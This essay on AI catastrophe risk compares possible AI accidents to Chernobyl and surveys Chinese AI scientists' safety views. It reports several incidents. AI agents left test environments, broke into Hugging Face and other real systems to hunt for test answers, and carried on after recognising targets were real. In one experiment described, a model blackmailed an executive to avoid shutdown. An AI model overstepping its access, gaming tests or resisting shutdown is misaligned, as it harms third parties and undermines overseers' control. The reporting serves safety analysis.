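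Armed forces do sometimes act on false information that AI helped to produce, so the retaliation step is less far-fetched than it may seem. In September CNN reported on an "entirely false" intelligence report, partly generated by AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed American troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air, according to passages quoted in *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026). That title greatly overstates the incident, but the case shows how an error that begins with software can lead to the point of armed action before people catch it.

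### The agents that got out

The earlier steps of the hacking scenario have already happened, although not all in one case and not with such consequences. In July 2026 OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set them. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models got in on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. On 16 July it disclosed the intrusion and reported it to the police, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

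The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached accounts belonging to users of at least two other services, and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and data, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*. Many thousands of developers build on those files, so a hidden change could have spread to all of them. OpenAI called the breach the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

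Some of the details closely resemble those of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to run a safety test. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on duty investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

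The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. In the most serious incident, the model obtained login details and accessed a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

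Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The false statement about internet access partly supports this view, but in all four runs that affected the first company, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and carried on. In the third incident, a newer model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases. In September it disclosed a fourth, which Muncaster (2026) covered in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

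The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so the hospital in the scenario might never find out. That would make mistaken retaliation less likely, but it would also give whoever ran the agent more time to do damage.

The most clearly international case began on 19 June, when an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the affair through emails and messages that the government later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the Australians until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the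 public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

It is disputed whether this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that archived copies of the site show it directed every visitor to a part that needed no password, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this would be a hack in the usual sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs. There is better evidence of real attack techniques in other cases. The non-profit research lab Transluce found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used such techniques in May and June while doing routine searches for data, against targets including another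 Australian health body and an American university library.

None of these cases comes near Chernobyl in harm, since no account reports a death or lasting damage to anyone's systems. They come closer on some other conditions. An American company's agents acted on Australian government systems and, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026), took over a German website. The companies' openness varied. Anthropic told its test partner and began contacting the victims three days after identifying the incidents, while the Australians waited for months. Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself described the Hugging Face breach as a warning to the world. That description seems about right, because the breach showed that a serious accident was possible, but almost all the harm was to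 computer security.

### The outages of November

Several outages caused wider disruption in mid-November 2026. A fault at Microsoft interrupted email and other office software around the world. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems, and a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes how people responded on social media with irritation, jokes and conspiracy theories.

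The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them. Nobody has shown that an AI system caused any of them either, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues point to an indirect connection. AI tools are finding many new security flaws, organisations are hurrying to fix them before hackers can use them, and hurried fixes can break things. This is a real downside of AI progress, but it would be misleading to call it an AI accident, because people chose to install the updates and the alternative was to leave known flaws unfixed.

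The outages did far more visible harm to ordinary people than the Hugging Face breach, and many people were ready to suspect AI without any evidence. This suggests that in a worse disaster, the public might lose trust in AI before investigators had established whether it was to blame. AI might also escape blame it deserved, if a government or company insisted that the cause was a routine fault and nobody could check.

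### Where the comparison fails

Swedish scientists could tell within about a day, from the particles and the wind, that the fallout from Chernobyl had probably come from a Soviet reactor. An intrusion by an AI agent leaves no such evidence of its origin, and in July the culprit was identified only through the developer's own admission. An AI accident could therefore be harder to trace than a nuclear one, and easier for another country to mistake for an attack.

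A flawed AI model can also run in thousands of places at once. The Soviet Union had other reactors of the Chernobyl type, but engineers could visit each one and change its control rods. Anthropic acted even faster in June when it switched off its two models, but no developer could switch off an open-weight model that way. The most dangerous version of the accident might therefore be one that continues after people understand its cause.

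The Chernobyl comparison overstates how much a disaster determines a technology's future. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, largely because of cost, and France kept running its large fleet after Chernobyl in 1986. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers to compare the danger for AI with the Hindenburg, the German airship that caught fire in 1937. Futurism quotes him as saying that the disaster destroyed global interest in airships. It killed only 36 people, so a fairly small accident can turn the public against a technology if the pictures are terrible enough. But aeroplanes were already overtaking airships, whereas AI has no obvious replacement. Many people and companies also depend on AI, which makes it harder to abandon than airships or nuclear power.

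The comparison also leaves out some of the worst possibilities. Chernobyl was an accident, so it offers little guidance on deliberate misuse, including the cyberattacks by non-state groups that scientists have warned about. The comparison also depends on people being able to investigate, argue and change the rules afterward, which might not be possible after a complete loss of control.

In a 2023 essay, CNAS applied the comparison to China. It argued that the nuclear arms race had drawn attention away from a simpler danger, a badly run civilian plant, and that authoritarian mismanagement had made the disaster worse. It warned that Beijing's hurry to make progress had invited disaster before and could do so again with AI. The argument about misplaced attention has held up well. The accidents of 2026 came from routine tests and searches for data, while much of the debate was about which country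 would win.

The second part looks weaker. The best-documented accidents happened at American companies, and one of those companies took almost three months to tell a friendly government, so secrecy evidently doesn't require an authoritarian state. But this isn't good evidence that Chinese laboratories are safer. Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them, and it published the results. Other developers may have similar cases that they haven't found or disclosed. Thorbecke reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot also exploited a gap in its test environment, according to an American security firm. The political system may matter more for what happens after an accident. In Australia, a senator's request made almost 100 pages of correspondence public within about two months of the prime minister's announcement, and it's hard to imagine the same happening in Beijing.

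### Would a smaller accident help?

Some people half hope for a limited accident, bad enough to frighten governments into regulating AI but not bad enough to be a catastrophe. There is some precedent for accidents prompting regulation. Within weeks of the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading of individual shares. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the United States and the Soviet Union, still Cold War rivals, both signed a convention that requires countries to give prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

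The events of 2026 fit this pattern so far. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It has since added live monitoring, stronger barriers around its tests and stricter controls on training, as *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports. OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra. The Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. In Australia, the Medicare case led to a taskforce and strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

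There are good reasons not to rely on this. OpenAI's early warnings in May and June did not stop the tests, and people who have seen several harmless incidents may expect the next one to be harmless too. Governments can also draw the wrong lesson. If the doubts about the Medicare portal are correct, Australia based part of its response on a badly configured website, while the agents' more aggressive behaviour towards other targets received less attention. Rules made after an accident also tend to be designed for that accident. On one day in August 2015, the trading pauses designed after the flash crash were triggered nearly 1,300 times, and they made some funds harder to price when investors most needed to know their value.

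An accident on the scale of Chernobyl would be much harder to defend as a useful lesson, even leaving aside the people it killed, because a frightened public might reject uses of AI that save lives. Countries that gave up nuclear power or never built it burned more coal and gas instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, which gives some idea of how many people can die when a technology loses its reputation.

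A limited accident would do the most good if it changed what the competitors believe about the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a well-documented accident could move both sides from racing to pacing. But the US and China would both have to accept the same account of what went wrong. If each blamed the other, both would have a reason to speed up.

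## What dangers do leading Chinese AI scientists describe?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have explained their fears to other audiences at much greater length than the short quotations in Knight's Wired article. Their arguments can't show what Knight's interviewees had in mind, but they provide a detailed Chinese case for worrying about catastrophe and reveal where that case is weak.

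### The Capitol Hill discussion

On 29 April 2026, about six weeks before the BAAI conference, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined online from China. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue, the Tsinghua professor who denies that there is a single AI race, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Broadband Breakfast covered the event in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and Pekingnology published a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

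Sanders asked whether scientists who speak of human extinction were exaggerating. Zeng answered that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes people at everything, can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. He, Xue and Tegmark had backed a public call to stop developing superintelligence. Zeng's argument is about the burden of proof and doesn't show that superintelligence would be dangerous. He also gave no probability, unlike Krueger, who put the risk above 50 percent if nobody acts. But if a mistake could be irreversible, it seems reasonable to ask developers to show that the system is safe first.

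Zeng also said that catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, because people misjudge the systems they already have. Companies encourage the public to believe that AI understands them, and sometimes that it is conscious or has emotions. In Zeng's view, it only processes information and doesn't understand what people mean by love. When he told a journalist that AI has no real emotions, the journalist didn't believe him. Zeng didn't explain how this mistake could lead to catastrophe. Presumably, people who overrate a system's understanding will trust it with decisions they would otherwise make themselves, and then fail to foresee how it will go wrong.

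That reading fits his account of how people lose control. He said it depends on whether they hand decisions to AI and whether they can tell when and how they should step in. With older systems, a person looked at the output and decided what to do with it. Newer systems act on their own, and may do so too fast for anyone to spot the danger in time.

Krueger instead argued that developers can't reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, and that a system with the wrong goal would resist being switched off because it couldn't pursue the goal afterwards. Zeng's account doesn't depend on assumptions about a system's goals, which makes it easier to accept and to check against events. It fits OpenAI's Hugging Face breach fairly well, because the company gave its agents freedom to act and then let the test continue after an alarm. But it doesn't cover a system that works against people's efforts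 to regain control, which is the case that worries Krueger most.

Tegmark described an experiment in which a model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. It searched the company's email, found that the executive responsible for the shutdown was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Nobody had told it to use blackmail. Zeng replied that such behaviour comes from people. His institute had sorted AI threats into 94 classes for a safety benchmark and found a counterpart in human society for every one. He called AI "a mirror" and predicted that it will be able to reproduce every kind of human misconduct.

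The prediction is useful as a warning to developers, who should expect a model to pick up any trick that is common in human writing. It is less convincing as a claim about where all the danger comes from. People drew up the 94 classes, and they would have struggled to list a kind of harm that nobody had ever done. Models also learn by trial and reward, which can produce behaviour that isn't in the human record. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. A system that can surprise experts at Go may also find new ways to cause harm.

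### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Zeng argued that "mathematically provably 100% safe AI" may be out of reach. He cited Hilbert's programme, the German mathematician David Hilbert's attempt in the 1920s to find rules for mathematics that were complete (they would settle every statement), consistent (they would never lead to a contradiction) and decidable (a mechanical procedure could tell whether any given statement follows from them). Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to apply, leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

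His claim is close to a real theorem. Suppose somebody builds a checker, C, that reads any program and always correctly labels it safe or unsafe. Somebody could then write a program, P, that runs C on P's own code, then deletes every file on the computer if C labels P safe and stops without doing anything if C labels P unsafe. C is wrong about P either way, so no such checker can exist. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a general version, which covers any question about what programs compute unless the answer is the same for all of them.

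But the theorem applies only to a checker that must give the right answer for *every* program. A checker that may also answer "don't know" can approve only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It would turn away everything else, including P and many harmless programs, but would never approve an unsafe one. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Gödel's result is limited in the same way. It shows that for any given set of rules, there are some statements the rules can't prove or disprove, but it gives no reason to think that "this AI system never opens a network connection" is one of them.

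So Gödel's and Turing's results don't rule out provably safe AI. Zeng hedged his conclusion with "may" and "maybe", but he was wrong to also call it a scientific fact.

The main obstacles to proving a model safe are practical. The seL4 proof took years, though it covered about 8,700 lines of code that people had written with a proof in mind. A frontier model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can say what most of them do. A proof also needs an exact statement of what "safe" means. Nobody knows how to write one for "never harms people", though it can be done for "never opens a network connection". Finally, the proof's assumptions must be true. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test environments had no internet access, so a valid proof that Claude could do no harm from an offline computer would not have helped the companies whose systems Claude entered.

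Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, which he received for his work on the theory of computation, has made a more careful version of Zeng's point. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports his view that safety matters more for AGI because, unlike traditional algorithm design, it lacks theoretical guarantees. He claims only that these guarantees are missing, so researchers might still find them. Some Western researchers are trying to build "guaranteed safe" AI, which would be futile if Zeng's argument were correct.

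Little in Zeng's position depends on Gödel. His practical conclusion, that people should make AI as safe as they can before moving on to more powerful systems, follows just as well from the fact that nobody has a proof today.

### Could superintelligence be benevolent?

Sanders read out an earlier remark of Zeng's that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. Zeng had also asked why a superintelligence should be kind to people if people don't treat other forms of life with kindness. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, traces the ant comparison to an interview in March 2024. According to MIRI, Zeng had made a stronger claim in 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and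 the long term.

Krueger had just used a similar comparison. He said humans regularly wipe out other species by destroying their habitat for their own projects, and a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would most likely do the same to humans. Zeng said he "respectfully" disagreed. He thinks AI learns how to treat the weak from the record of what people do. If people treated animals better, AI could learn from that, and a superintelligence might turn out "super altruistic" instead of "super evil" and live alongside people and other animals in what he calls a symbiotic society.

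Zeng doesn't expect a good outcome from present technology. He drew on Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that knowledge and action are one. Zeng said that a model contains neither good nor evil before training, and that human data puts both into it. To choose the good, it would need real understanding, which he thinks current systems lack. He therefore thinks a good outcome requires a scientific breakthrough.

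Zeng explained part of the reason in a People's Daily interview, which China Daily excerpted in February in *Superintelligence development* (2026). Developers usually give a model human values by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng expects this to fail for superintelligence. He adds that people probably wouldn't understand much of what a superintelligence thinks and does, and they can't sensibly rate what they don't understand. He would prefer a system that develops empathy and moral intuition of its own. Since nobody knows whether the result would be altruistic or malevolent, he concludes that it is better to slow down.

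The hopeful part of this has at least two problems. The first is that there may be too little time. People's treatment of animals has changed over generations, while the length of task that AI can handle now doubles in months, and better behaviour from today wouldn't remove the older record from the training data. The second is that an altruistic AI may not take our side. People kill tens of billions of farm animals every year. A superintelligence that cared about all living things, and had worked out its morality for itself, might decide that the kindest thing was to stop us, by force if necessary.

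Krueger's comparison isn't conclusive either. Humans destroy habitats because they want land and resources, and whether an AI system would seek them depends on how people train it. His stronger argument is that developers can't reliably set a system's goals or tell whether they have succeeded. Zeng doesn't dispute this. The two disagree about whether a good outcome is likely to be possible, but they agree that nobody currently knows how to reach one.

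Other Chinese scientists' views span the same range. Yao has been at least as bleak as Krueger. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. He said the destruction might come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank). His certainty is hard to justify. A more powerful species would be able to eliminate us, but his remarks there don't explain why it would.

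Huang Tiejun of BAAI, by contrast, began as an optimist. In a 2015 article he hoped that a machine "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people and would carry evolution further than human bodies could. He admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that it was too early to know whether angels or devils would arrive. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mostly on Chinese-language sources, follows his views from that article to 2025.

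Zeng's hope also conflicts with Xue Lan's view, stated in a July 2026 interview, that humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems. A superintelligence with its own morality could refuse an order it thought wrong, and Zeng has asked whether humans should stay "the top of the pyramid". Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, has argued that a machine can't become intelligent without some freedom, and so can't be completely obedient. If he is right, humans can keep ultimate control only over systems below some level of intelligence, which would be a reason to stop short of superintelligence.

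### Rules that arrive late

Xue, who studies public policy, talked at the Capitol more about why governments are unprepared for AI than about what it might do. He said international efforts so far were "not enough and not very effective" and gave three reasons. The risks are very uncertain, so people may not see them coming. Technology changes much faster than the rules for it. Geopolitical tension makes it hard for the leading countries to design safeguards together.

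These problems make one another worse. A government unsure about a risk tends to wait for evidence, and by the time the evidence arrives, the technology has advanced. Uncertainty also makes it easier for each country to suspect that the other's warnings are a trick to slow it down.

Xue described China's answer to the speed problem as "agile" governance, in which regulators act quickly, accept that the first version of a rule will have gaps, and fix them later. This seems sensible for fake news or content that is harmful to children. It is much less suitable for a catastrophe, because there may be no chance to fix the rule after the failure that exposes the gap. Xue makes an exception for clear danger to the public, but only to his advice that regulators avoid heavy punishments.

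He was more direct about the dangers in the July interview, which the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily published and Pekingnology translated. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and "systemic" effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear. He also warned against recursive self-improvement without human engineers, a stage he said "must be avoided", because nobody could know how capable the result would become. BAAI's press release had reported a more hopeful view from its conference panel.

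Such statements may not be entirely candid. Logogram notes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public, and that some may talk about AI safety partly to join a global class of far-sighted experts. But Logogram also points out that most of the statements it collected were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners. Xue's People's Daily interview also suggests that the concern is sincere, since he warns about losing control even while spending much of the interview praising China's leadership.

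Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, worries about a more immediate gap in the rules. On 25 March 2026, at the Boao Forum, a large annual conference in southern China, he said that every AI agent must have a clearly identified person or organisation responsible for it, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhang Yaqin* (2026). He reasoned that the industry was moving from systems that generate text and images to systems that act, and that consumer agents in particular were multiplying explosively.

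The accidents later that year made this look like good advice. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward. But a rule about responsibility helps mainly after an accident, and it depends on somebody being able to trace the agent, which is difficult with an open-weight model.

Xue played down that difficulty in a March 2024 panel discussion, translated by Bit Wise (2024) in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* He argued that people who intend to do evil will always find a way, whether or not a model is open, so the priority should be a system to stop them. But openness still matters if it lets more people do serious harm, or makes that harm easier. Xue's own example was biotechnology, where governments restrict access to the most dangerous pathogens for this reason. He may put more weight on misuse now that models are far more capable.

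Zhang Ya-Qin also shows that fear of catastrophe and enthusiasm for AI often go together. In another interview that March, relayed by the World Internet Conference (2026), he was optimistic that within about ten years people might work two days a week without losing pay, and predicted that robots could outnumber humans. A few weeks later in London, he signed a statement with Yao and several Western scientists. It warned that groups with limited technical skill might master some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). These views are compatible, because someone who expects AI to do most of the world's work has good reason to care who controls it.

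### Should safety hold capability back?

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one of the most active centres of AI safety research in China. He argued in the official magazine of China's internet regulator that companies build models first and add guardrails later, and that China must stop treating safety as an afterthought, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (June 2026).

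This goes back to a proposal Zhou and colleagues made at the end of 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety should improve as fast as capability. Progress would then follow a 45-degree line on a chart with capability along the bottom and safety up the side. *Position* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Zhou also co-wrote, uses the term "crippled AI" for systems in which the two are out of balance.

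The principle is close to the "pacing" in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The angle is harder to defend because it depends on the choice of tests. Suppose models have followed the 45-degree line exactly, and researchers then switch to a stricter safety test on which every model scores half as much. The same models would now follow a line of about 27 degrees, although they are no less safe than before. The law is meaningless without a measure of how much safety a given level of capability requires, and nobody has such a measure.

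Zhou also wants developers to design safety in from the beginning, making "safe AI" rather than trying to "make AI safe". Logogram credits him with supporting some of the best work in China on testing for dangerous capabilities, but doubts this proposal. The laboratory's main example, the model SafeWork-R1, doesn't seem to have been trained in a fundamentally different way from other frontier models. So Zhou has identified a real fault in the industry's usual approach but hasn't yet shown how to avoid it.

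Huang Tiejun disagrees that work on AI capability should wait. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When an interviewer asked him in mid-2025 whether advancing capability conflicted with advancing safety, he answered that one shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build a stronger shield. He gave no sign of having changed his mind about the letter, and credited it with delaying GPT-5. Logogram rightly calls that claim implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

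The idea of AI as both spear and shield fits some dangers better than others. Against a hacker with a powerful model, defenders with powerful models of their own may well be the best protection. AI defenses are less helpful if the defenders have lost control of their own AI system, particularly if the defenses are built from the same technology.

Huang's position also depends on how much time is left. In 2024 he predicted that within about 20 years AI would match people in everything they can do, leaving a long time to work on defences. By 2026 he was saying that researchers had found the path to AGI, according to the headline of Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. That path may still be long, but knowing it ought to make him more worried about whether the defences will be ready. Huang has called for as much investment in managing the risks as in development, but doubted that it would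 happen. Logogram found that his own institute had not been a major producer of safety research. The safety-testing agent that BAAI launched in June 2026 is some evidence of change, though it was one product out of four.

His predecessor Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, suggested spending less. Zhang told the 2024 panel he had heard a surprising figure at a closed-door meeting, that 95 percent of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes on safety. He asked whether AI, which might also lead to human extinction, shouldn't spend 10 or 15 percent. The nuclear figure is hearsay, but the argument doesn't really need it, because 10 percent seems low if extinction is a serious possibility.

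### How the views developed, and who stands behind them

Huang's 2015 article was early, as Singer and colleagues date the first concern about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, when it was confined to a small group. In a 2021 paper, Huang and six co-authors attributed the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine "consciousness" that people can't control. Logogram finds the paper confused in places but notes that it closely parallels Western work. The same year, an advisory committee under Xue wrote in ethical norms published for the Ministry of Science and Technology that AI must always remain under human control.

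The worry became more public in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. That November, China also attended the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England.

These scientists have long been exposed to the Western debate. Yao worked at American universities until 2004, and Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety research (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou on its steering committee. Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers, made the "Chernobyl moment" remark to Wired. Chinese and Western experts may use the same phrases because they have been drafting documents together.

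After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups wanted to run an equivalent. Institutions appeared in both Beijing and Shanghai, and Zeng announced a safety network of his own in June 2024. In the end China chose none of them. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a coalition. The founding members listed in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) include an institution connected with every one of the six scientists:

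| Scientist | Main post | Connected founding member |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's School of AI | Tsinghua University |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Tsinghua University |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Tsinghua University |
| Zeng Yi | Dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
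| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI | BAAI |

CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua. At a closed workshop that the association held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, Yao named three main risks from frontier AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The second probably refers to systems that slip out of control during long tasks, and the third to people who lose the ability to think for themselves because they rely on AI. These warnings are much milder than his talk of elimination two years earlier, perhaps partly because the audience included foreign science officials.

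CnAISDA has given these scientists a platform, but little power over Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. They thought the government supported it largely to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth took priority at home. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA didn't test models itself. Some of its members did, including Zhou's laboratory and BAAI, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of those tests sometimes unclear.

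## What have Chinese safety tests found?

Several of the institutions behind CnAISDA test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, as does Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety. Their results support the fear of misuse fairly well. There is less evidence on loss of control, and it is less consistent, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it.

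### Concordia's risk index

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia summarised the first results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

For each danger, a model gets a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how well it refuses, resists manipulation or stays honest. The risk index combines the two. One simple way to do this is to multiply capability by the share of safety that is missing:

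risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

Concordia's own formula may differ, but any sensible index would rise with capability and fall with safety. The models and scores below are invented.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 15 |
| C | 25 | 60 | 10 |

Models A and B are equally well behaved, but B's index is 50 percent higher because its failures matter more. Models A and C have the same index but pose different problems. If somebody strips out the safeguards, so that safety falls to zero, A's index rises to 50 and C's only to 25. The index alone doesn't show this difference, which matters most for open-weight models.

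In the first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index for any model had risen over the past year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures track the riskiest model released so far, so they can't fall even if most new models are safer. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell for the three kinds of misuse. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, so xAI's models may account for much of the 50 percent increase.

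Much of the increase seems to have come from greater capability, as with model B. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. The top score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and on CyBench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, from 25 to 40. The safeguards were often poor. In one biology test, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful questions. When Concordia tried 31 kinds of jailbreak, only 40 percent of models scored above 80 out of 100.

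Concordia assesses loss-of-control risk partly with MASK, an honesty test that compares what a model claims under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia considers dishonesty an early warning sign because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. This is a reasonable but indirect measure, since a model that lies to please a user won't necessarily resist being switched off.

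On 29 May 2026, two weeks before the BAAI conference, Concordia reported in its newsletter that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, but safety against loss of control had stagnated (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). The improvement is consistent with AISI's finding that jailbreaks were taking its testers much longer. One would expect this difference between misuse and loss of control if developers fix what they can easily check, because it is much easier to tell whether a reply contains instructions for making a poison than whether a model would accept correction in a situation nobody has tried.

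Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the headline of its August update, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold", without naming the threshold. A severalfold rise is much larger than the 17 to 50 percent in the first report. In the simple formula above, a model that starts with a capability of 50 can at most double its index by becoming more capable. Any further rise has to come from a lower safety score, where small changes have large effects. A fall from 95 to 85, for example, triples the index. Concordia may also have changed the tests or the formula in the new version, in which case some of the rise would have nothing to do with the models. The update is a reason for concern, but a severalfold rise in the index doesn't mean that the world became several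 times more dangerous.

### The 94 classes of threat

The 94 classes that Zeng Yi mentioned at the Capitol come from a benchmark that his Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published in February. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 22 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. Only seven of the 94 classes concern catastrophic or existential risks. Others cover hate speech, clumsy robots and fraudulent recycling, so the total shows how broad the benchmark is but is little guide to catastrophic risk.

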